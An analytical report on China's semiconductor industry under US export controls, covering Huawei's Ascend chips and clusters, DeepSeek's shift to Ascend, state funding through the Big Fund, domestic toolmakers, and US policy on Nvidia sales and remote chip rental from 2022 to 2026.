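Epoch AI almost agrees with Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI thinks some remained. They differ most on the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had rejected slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei then designed the 950PR to use it only for prefill, where bandwidth matters least. Patel and colleagues made their forecast before this change, and it was too low by half or more.

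### Clusters and stacked chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, as India did with PARAM in 1991. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in one rack. One CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 300 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 such systems were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has all 384 chips, they contain more than half of the 910Cs shipped in 2025.

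Large clusters work well only if data moves quickly between chips. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed, although that speed is less than half of Nvidia's. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for up to 8,192 chips, which is too many for such a network. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections that can become congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network, which is a poor guide to how much arrives on time.

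The design is better suited to models that consist of hundreds of separate parts called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Many recent models are built this way. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores less and needs less bandwidth. But if the software places the experts badly, the chips spend their time waiting for one another.

The Atlas 950 that Huawei displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 AI chips, an eighth of the number in the maximum design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei says these systems are already in large-scale commercial use but has not said what size customers are buying. It also admits that it can't produce enough chips to meet domestic demand, and using more chips per system makes that shortage worse.

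Huawei is also trying to fit more transistors into each chip by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. SMIC can't print much finer patterns without EUV machines, but two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area. Huawei first used the technique for part of a phone processor in 2026 and reported a 54% increase in density. It also reported a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in speed, but it measured them at different voltages, so a user can't have both at once.

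Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips. If 70% of phone dies work, both dies will work in about half of all two-die stacks. At the same defect density, only 12% of very large AI dies work, so both would work in fewer than 2% of stacks. Huawei could avoid most of that loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but some would still fail during bonding. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone processor, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

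Huawei plans to start stacking circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030. Until then, it must rely mainly on larger packages with more silicon. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that the 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI expects the 970 to approach the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind. Nvidia, whose circuits are much denser, reportedly plans to stack them in 2028.

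The bonding machines are mostly outside the export controls, so China can still buy them. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one important type, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. China may be starting another stockpile.

### DeepSeek and the software problem

Programmers usually write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which they have spent nearly two decades improving. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was released in 2018 and is less developed. This hampered DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

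Training a model on a new system is harder than running a finished one. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the rest. Running a model requires far fewer chips to work together, and an operator can restart a failed group without losing much work.

DeepSeek plans to run its models on Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. They would provide as much computing power as about 80,000 Nvidia H100s and cost some 40 billion yuan, or $6 billion, at Huawei's asking price. The same report says frontier Chinese AI companies still train their models largely on Nvidia chips.

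In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes much less computing than pre-training, in which a developer builds the model from a huge body of text. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls the result an advance but says that Chinese chips still struggle with training. The claim also comes from a local government with an interest in Huawei's success.

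DeepSeek has since put more of its own work into Ascend. On September 30, 2026, it published programming tools for the chips, which it had developed with Huawei's support and tuned for a system of 128 Ascend 950s (Business Standard, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). The tools use TileLang, an open programming language that DeepSeek considers simpler than CUDA. Programs written in such a language are easier to move between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

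In early November, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that the 950 would be the main hardware for the full training. A finished V5 would be much stronger evidence than the June result, but it is still only a plan, and DeepSeek's last known attempt of this kind failed.

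Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel call the Ascend ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI puts Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Shan and Patel tested the 950PR themselves and examined DeepSeek's new code, so their view of the tools deserves weight. But good tools for running models don't prove that thousands of chips can train one reliably, and the public evidence on training still supports Epoch AI's caution.

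Export controls probably sped up this part of indigenization. Without them, DeepSeek would have had little reason to spend its engineers' time on a weaker chip. Every large customer that puts engineers to work on Huawei's chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, as American companies have long done for Nvidia.

### What Huawei might have made with open supply

Huawei would have designed AI chips even without technology denial, since it announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, seven months before it joined the Entity List. On paper, the 910 was ahead of Nvidia's best chip, but by 2026 Huawei was about four years behind. The most obvious cause is the loss of TSMC as a manufacturer, which kept Huawei on processes with half the transistor density of Nvidia's.

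Not all of the four years is delay, however, because Nvidia also pulled ahead of rivals with unrestricted access to TSMC, such as Intel, and Huawei might have fallen behind even with that access. It is hard to compare a single specification from 2019 with a whole product line today, but a reasonable guess is a delay of two to four years in per-chip performance.

The effect on quantity is larger but even harder to estimate. The memory controls probably reduce Huawei's 2026 output by well under 70%, though the loss could still be a million chips or more. The 70% figure comes from comparing Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips with the 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible with unlimited HBM. But 5 million 910Cs would have needed 40 million HBM stacks, three times the whole Chinese stockpile, during a worldwide shortage. Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for many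 of them, and SMIC might not have had enough wafers.

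## State money and guaranteed buyers in China's chip industry

China was paying to build a chip industry years before the United States restricted what it could buy. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the industry, and later that year the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan followed in 2015. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026), China aimed to meet 40% of its own chip needs by 2020 and 70% by 2025. China fell well short of both targets.

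China's policy of supporting its chip industry predates the current round of US controls, which began with ZTE in 2018. The controls may have expanded that policy, and they gave Chinese suppliers customers they had not won with state money alone.

### Three rounds of the Big Fund

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. Its first round started with 98.7 billion yuan, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure*, and eventually invested 139 billion, according to Asia Society's *China’s Big Fund 3.0*. The Ministry of Finance is the largest of the third round's 19 shareholders, with 17%, according to Pan in the South China Morning Post. The others include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments (Fortune, 2024).

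| Round | Billion yuan | Billion dollars, at the May 2024 exchange rate | Main investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | 139 | 19 | Foundries such as SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker Naura |
| Second, 2019 | 204 | 28 | Foundries and memory makers, with more for their suppliers |
| Third, 2024 | 344 | 47.5 | Equipment and materials, packaging, AI chips |

The rounds grew, but so did China's economy, by about half in yuan terms between 2014 and 2019 and by more than a third in the next five years. Had the fund grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 213 billion yuan in 2019 and 291 billion in 2024. In that case, the controls account for none of the second round and about 15% of the third. If each round would have stayed at 139 billion yuan without the controls, they account for 270 billion, or about 40% of everything the fund has raised. The higher figure is possible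 because the early rounds led to corruption cases, which might have persuaded the government to scale back if it had felt less threatened.

The controls had a clearer effect on what the fund invested in. According to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), the first round backed 75 projects at 23 companies, including the big foundries. The second still made its largest investment, $1.5 billion, in SMIC, but put more into the supply chain as US restrictions grew. The third has largely shifted from factories for older chips to the equipment, materials and packaging that foreign suppliers might withhold.

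The third round seems to be spending its 344 billion yuan slowly, so that figure is a poor guide to what chip companies have received. The round began operating on December 31, 2024, and planned to invest an initial 93 billion yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. But DIGITIMES dates its first deal to September 2025, when it invested 450 million yuan in Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for bonding stacked chips. Other disclosed deals include 300 million yuan for a chip design business and 2 billion yuan for research on parts for etching and lithography machines. The Big Fund also backed Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, in a $362 million deal. Together these deals come to about 5 billion yuan, or 1.5% of the round's capital. The true total is higher because the fund has also bought stakes in at least three AI chip companies for undisclosed sums.

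### Local funds, tax relief and plans

Cities also invest in chip companies, and sometimes take risks that private investors won't. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes how Hefei bought into CXMT in 2016, when the memory maker had no products or customers. Hefei's investment vehicle began with 10 million yuan. In July 2026, CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange.

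Insurers and chip companies have started funds too. China Life, the country's largest insurer, is committing nearly 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) to an eight-year chip fund. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) links this and other state-backed funds to Beijing's call for "patient" capital. CXMT leads a fund of 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) for long-term research. The fund's investors include an affiliate of the toolmaker AMEC, an Alibaba-linked company and a Shanghai state fund, according to *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race* (Avcioglu, 2026).

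Adding up the announced sums would count some money more than once. When the Shanghai state fund invests in CXMT's fund, for example, both funds' totals include the same money. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) announces 4.71 billion yuan for 17 smaller funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan. Only four of the 17 are for chips, and most of the 22.89 billion comes from other investors.

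None of these totals include tax relief or cheap loans from state banks. Since 2020, for example, China has offered qualifying makers of 28 nm or finer chips a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax.

Some of the largest reported sums are plans that Beijing may never have carried out in full, and the reports cited here don't show that companies received the money. In December 2022 three sources told Reuters that China would spend more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) over five years, mainly on subsidies and tax credits (The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*). In December 2025 officials were discussing incentives worth 200 to 500 billion yuan ($28 to $70 billion), according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025). Asianet Newsable reports that these would add to existing support.

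OODA Loop's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (2022) describes a planned package that included a 20% subsidy on purchases of Chinese chipmaking equipment. By January 2026 the industry ministry was offering a similar subsidy of up to 15%, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*.

### Why toolmakers needed customers

The price of a single machine matters little to a chip factory, so a subsidy gives it little reason to buy a Chinese one. Suppose a factory makes chips worth 10 billion yuan a year and is considering a Chinese etching machine that costs 20 million yuan. A 15% subsidy saves the factory 3 million yuan once. If the machine spoils 0.5% of the factory's chips, the loss is 50 million yuan every year. A sensible manager will buy the proven foreign machine for as long as it is available.

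A toolmaker can't improve its machines if factories won't use them, because many faults appear only when a machine processes thousands of wafers alongside other equipment. Few factories will let an unproven machine do that. The state can pay for a toolmaker's laboratory, but it can't easily persuade a profitable factory with money to take this risk.

The US restrictions of 2023 forced Chinese chip factories to work with domestic suppliers, according to a former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker. The employee told Reuters that SMIC had previously preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". The Reuters report, which Daily Sabah published as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), also says that Naura was testing etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm production line soon after introducing them at 14 nm. Naura had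 developed parts to replace worn ones in machines from the American company Lam Research, which could no longer service them.

A factory that has lost its foreign suppliers is an especially good place to test Chinese machines. TrendForce reports that JHICC, a memory maker on the Entity List, lets Chinese companies test new equipment and materials on a working production line.

Chinese toolmakers' sales have risen quickly. In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose 30% to 16 billion yuan and AMEC's rose 44% to 5 billion. Naura also filed 779 patents that year, more than twice as many as in 2020. In the first half of 2026, sales at most of China's eight main toolmakers grew by between 13.8% and 69%. By then, a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment was also sending customers to Chinese suppliers, so technology denial doesn't explain all of this growth.

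### Orders to buy Chinese

Beijing has since turned this pressure into an unpublished rule. During 2025, officials began requiring companies that wanted to build or expand a chip factory to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Reuters learned of the rule from three people familiar with the matter. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment isn't fully available.

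The rule therefore has the most effect on factories making older chips, which US controls restrict least. These factories can still buy many American, Japanese and European machines, but must now choose Chinese ones for at least half of their equipment. Beijing's policy directly causes these Chinese purchases, although Beijing might not have adopted the rule without the threat of further controls. On advanced lines, US controls account for more of the purchases of Chinese equipment.

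Estimates of how much Chinese equipment the factories now use depend on what is measured. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, cites a Chinese research firm's figures showing that in 2025 Chinese machines made up 23% of equipment purchases by value and 35% of all machines installed in factories. The installed share had been 25% a year earlier, as Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also reports.

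The 35% more likely covers machines that factories installed during the year than all their installed machines, because a rise of ten percentage points in one year is too fast for a share of the total. If factories had 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, and added 25 more, about 19 of the new ones would have to be Chinese for the share to reach 35%. Those 19 would account for only 23% of spending, so each foreign machine would have to cost about ten times as much as a Chinese one. If the 35% covers only the year's installations, foreign machines would cost a more plausible 1.8 times as much.

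The share by value is the better measure because it can be compared with the 2023 estimates of 9.6% from CSIS and 15% from Bernstein. The Chinese share grew by 8 to 13 percentage points in two years. However, the three estimates may use different methods, and stockpiling had lowered the 2023 share.

Chinese suppliers are progressing fastest in the easier kinds of equipment. They provide about half of the machines for cleaning wafers and removing photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and more than 40% of those for etching and depositing films. YMTC aims to use 70% Chinese equipment but still depends on foreign suppliers for its advanced memory (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth 850 million yuan. The orders averaged 2 million yuan,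 or less than $300,000, so most must have been for parts.

### A captive market for AI chips

Denial had a similar effect on AI chips. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told the Mexican business magazine Expansión that American restrictions took away Chinese companies' foreign options, creating a captive market for Huawei. Smaller companies gained too. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Moore Threads, another chip designer, raised about 8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai that December. The global AI boom would have increased demand for chips anyway, but without the controls much more of that demand would have gone to Nvidia.

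Beijing has since discouraged purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and it may soon guarantee Chinese chipmakers a much larger market. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* relays a Bloomberg report on a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. If half of the money went to technology, those suppliers would receive at least 800 billion yuan in orders, more than all three rounds of the Big Fund. The plan is not final, and Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, so more orders alone won't increase its output much.

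Huawei's leaders have argued that sanctions help China's chip industry. In March 2023 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said the industry would be reborn under them. Sales figures partly support his claim, but Huawei has an interest in making it. If Washington believes that controls strengthen China, it may relax them, and if Beijing believes it, Huawei can expect more support. Sanctions also cost Huawei nearly $30 billion in annual revenue when its losses were at their worst, mostly from phones, according to Expansión.

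Some companies therefore gained while others lost. Naura and Cambricon won customers who would otherwise have bought foreign products. Those customers got worse machines or chips, often at higher prices, and their losses don't appear in the suppliers' accounts.

### Failed projects

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017. It promised to invest 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the Big Fund's first round, in making 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Local officials backed it even though it had no working manufacturing process and no customers. HSMC hired a former research chief of TSMC and bought a DUV machine from ASML, but then pledged the machine as security for a bank loan. It ran out of money in 2020 and closed in 2021 without making a chip.

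Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate, borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and build memory factories. It defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and went through a court-supervised restructuring. In 2025, its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. But YMTC, the memory maker Unigroup helped found, survived and is now one of China's most important chip companies.

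In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed it. The government still raised the fund's largest round two years later. According to Tom's Hardware, the same company manages that round.

HSMC and Unigroup's borrowing both predate the controls on SMIC, so the controls did not cause these failures. The failures show how state money worked when companies could still buy foreign products. Guaranteed customers reduce the risk that a good product never gets a trial, but they also give a supplier less reason to improve. Competition between Naura, AMEC and others may limit this problem in equipment. Huawei faces less pressure to improve because it can sell nearly every AI chip it makes.

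State support is difficult to convert into a subsidy per chip because the Big Fund receives shares in return for its money, and some have become valuable. In June 2026 it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Suppose the state invests 1 billion yuan for eight years and gets exactly 1 billion back, when an investor would have wanted 5% a year. The subsidy is the return it gave up, about 480 million yuan. Dividing the whole investment by the number of chips would overstate the subsidy per chip by a factor of two, and counting only money the state failed to recover would put it at zero.

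### What firm-level studies find

Economists have tried to measure whether US restrictions made Chinese companies innovate more. Liu and colleagues found large increases in their study of the 2007 rule on goods with military uses, but most research on the Entity List has less clear results. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found a decline in innovation. It identified 182 companies on the Entity List among about 28,000 Chinese companies that regularly file patents, and compared companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with similar companies that were not on it.

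Two other studies of companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges found increases. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* covers manufacturers, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers 2017 to 2022.

| Study | Restriction | Research spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on military uses | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% |
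| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | No increase | |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Up 16.58% the next year, relative to the company's size | |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List | Up | Up |

Some of the disagreement arises because companies lost different things. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without such partners filed more patents overall. Companies that lose access to imported components have a reason to develop their own, but they have fewer people to do it with if they lose their research partners. Patenting also fell less at companies that already held many patents, which suggests that domestic skill can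 partly replace foreign help.

The two most detailed studies both found some gains among suppliers. Liu and colleagues found that, at the domestic suppliers they studied, only patents related to the restricted goods rose significantly. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in the fields that supply technology to listed companies' fields, and a decline in the fields that use technology from them. This fits the sales figures, which show toolmakers gaining and companies that need advanced chips losing.

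Research spending is harder to interpret because some studies measure it as a share of sales, or research intensity. If a company keeps its research budget the same and its sales fall by 14%, its research intensity rises by about 16%. The increase of 16.58% could therefore partly reflect lost sales. Hayakawa and Yang looked at both spending and intensity between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in either.

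State money also makes the results harder to interpret. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that government subsidies explain part of the increase, and that the increase was larger at state-owned companies. Liu and colleagues, however, found the response to the 2007 rule mostly at companies not owned by the state. They also cite a 2021 study by Nigmatulina, which found that sanctions helped the targeted Russian companies because the government subsidized them. If Beijing rewards companies for being put on the Entity List, a study of those companies measures the effect of those rewards as well as the effect of denial.

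None of these studies covers much of the period since the equipment controls of October 2022. Cao and colleagues' data end in 2021, and Liu and colleagues follow patents and research only to 2013. The best evidence on toolmakers since 2022 is still their sales and the accounts of people who work with them. Both suggest that technology denial and the purchase rules together helped Chinese toolmakers more than the earlier subsidies had.

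### The precedent of the 1960s

Chinese leaders compare the present effort in chips with "two bombs, one satellite", their name for the nuclear and space programmes of the 1960s. After the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970. Xi Jinping now calls for a "whole nation" effort in semiconductors, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and research centres.

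The bomb programme is a less encouraging precedent for China's chip industry than it sounds. The Takshashila Institution points out that earlier Soviet help had already given China a foundation to build on. The programme also had one customer, the state, which would pay almost any price for a few working devices, whereas a chip factory has to make millions of chips that buyers can afford.

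## Selling or withholding Nvidia chips from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia and some analysts claim that selling China somewhat weaker chips keeps it dependent on American technology and slows its own chipmakers. Opponents reply that the sales simply give China more computing power. US policy has changed often enough since 2022 to roughly test these claims. The US government restricted Nvidia's best chips, banned a weaker one, allowed it again and approved a stronger one, then tried to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

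### What Nvidia could sell

The Commerce Department rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is just under 16,000.

| Date | US measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) | Nvidia sells versions with slower links, the A800 and H800 |
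| October 2023 | A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself, with lower limits for chips that pack more performance into each square millimetre | Nvidia designs the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | Washington says it will grant H20 licences | Nvidia may sell again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Nvidia may sell the H200, with a licence |
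| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Renting abroad becomes much harder |

The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023). The rule's test for chips was easy to pass because Nvidia could slow the links between chips and leave the processor almost unchanged. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia's H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but more memory bandwidth, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

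President Trump's administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the US government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and about twice that of Huawei's 950.

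The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China on the presumption that they would refuse them. Under the new policy, a seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

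The policy applied only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for its own data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faced a presumption of denial, though it could rent them there.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

The 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly mention rented computing, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this guidance "widely cited". Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became large importers of AI chips, partly to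 serve Chinese tenants.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also covered the trained parameters of some advanced models. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, and it put nothing in its place for 18 months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the replacement in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated November 15. Unusually, the announcement states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

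The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, or roughly 220 of the newer B300s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit rules out training at that scale. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several small sites, because data centres that share work count as one.

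Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by asking no questions. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

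Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19, so the text may still change. The Bureau says its 2023 rule already covered rented computing, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The Bureau had earlier backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which it would not have needed if it already had that authority.

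### The two arguments

Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips, so the argument for selling is that they will buy fewer from Huawei if Nvidia's are available. Huawei would then have less money for research and less help from its customers' engineers in finding faults, while programmers would keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's chips would therefore improve more slowly, and the United States could still cut off China's supply of Nvidia chips later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, made a milder version of this argument in January 2026, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

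The first argument against selling Nvidia chips to China is that the Chinese government funds a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does, because it regards dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger in itself. The second is that Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, so Nvidia's sales take no customers from it. The third is that an imported chip adds computing power as soon as it is installed, while any damage to Huawei would take years to appear.

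The two sides disagree most about whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips of equal quality in a year, and the United States allows Nvidia to sell them 1 million.

| | Huawei can make 1.5 million | Huawei can make 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's sales without Nvidia | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Huawei's sales with Nvidia | 1.5 million | 2 million |
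| Chips that Nvidia's sales add to China's total | 1 million | None |

In 2026 China was clearly in the first column, since a memory shortage was limiting Huawei's output. But Nvidia could still hurt Huawei in two ways that chip counts don't measure. Competition would lower the high prices Huawei can charge during a shortage. And a laboratory with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to have its engineers work on Huawei's software, even if somebody else buys the Huawei chips.

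Licensed H200 sales could have added about as much computing power to China's supply as Huawei's entire 2026 output. Epoch AI estimates that output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, a ratio of 26 to 1 in Nvidia's favor. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. If all of them were H200s from Nvidia's 2026 output and all had arrived, counting them toward China's total would have lowered the ratio to about 12 to 1. This calculation assumes that the rest of Nvidia's chips serve non-Chinese users, and it leaves out smuggling, rented chips and other chipmakers.

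### Beijing turns chips away

Beijing kept most of the approved chips out of China. It had also resisted sales of the H20. About two weeks after Washington reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

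The H200 was a much better chip, and Chinese companies wanted it. Washington approved sales to ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China. Together they had about two thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make that year. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s.

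Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused to accept the H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's accounts suggest that some chips were getting through, or at least that customers were paying for them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25. Those sales were about 2% of its revenue and, even at $25,000 a chip, would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips.

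On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper AI chips to China, although the United States still allowed the shipments. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged for restricted Nvidia chips to reach China. Nvidia was under pressure to show that it obeyed export rules. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia expected no data-centre chip revenue from China in the next quarter.

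### What Chinese companies did

While Beijing restricted imports, China's leading AI companies kept using Nvidia chips abroad. The Journal reports that many trained their flagship models in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia, despite the government's campaign for domestic chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (from CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). To replace that third, China would have to increase its computing power from all other sources by about half.

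The November rule therefore hurt Chinese AI developers immediately. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when Tencent could train its next models. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another model developer, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

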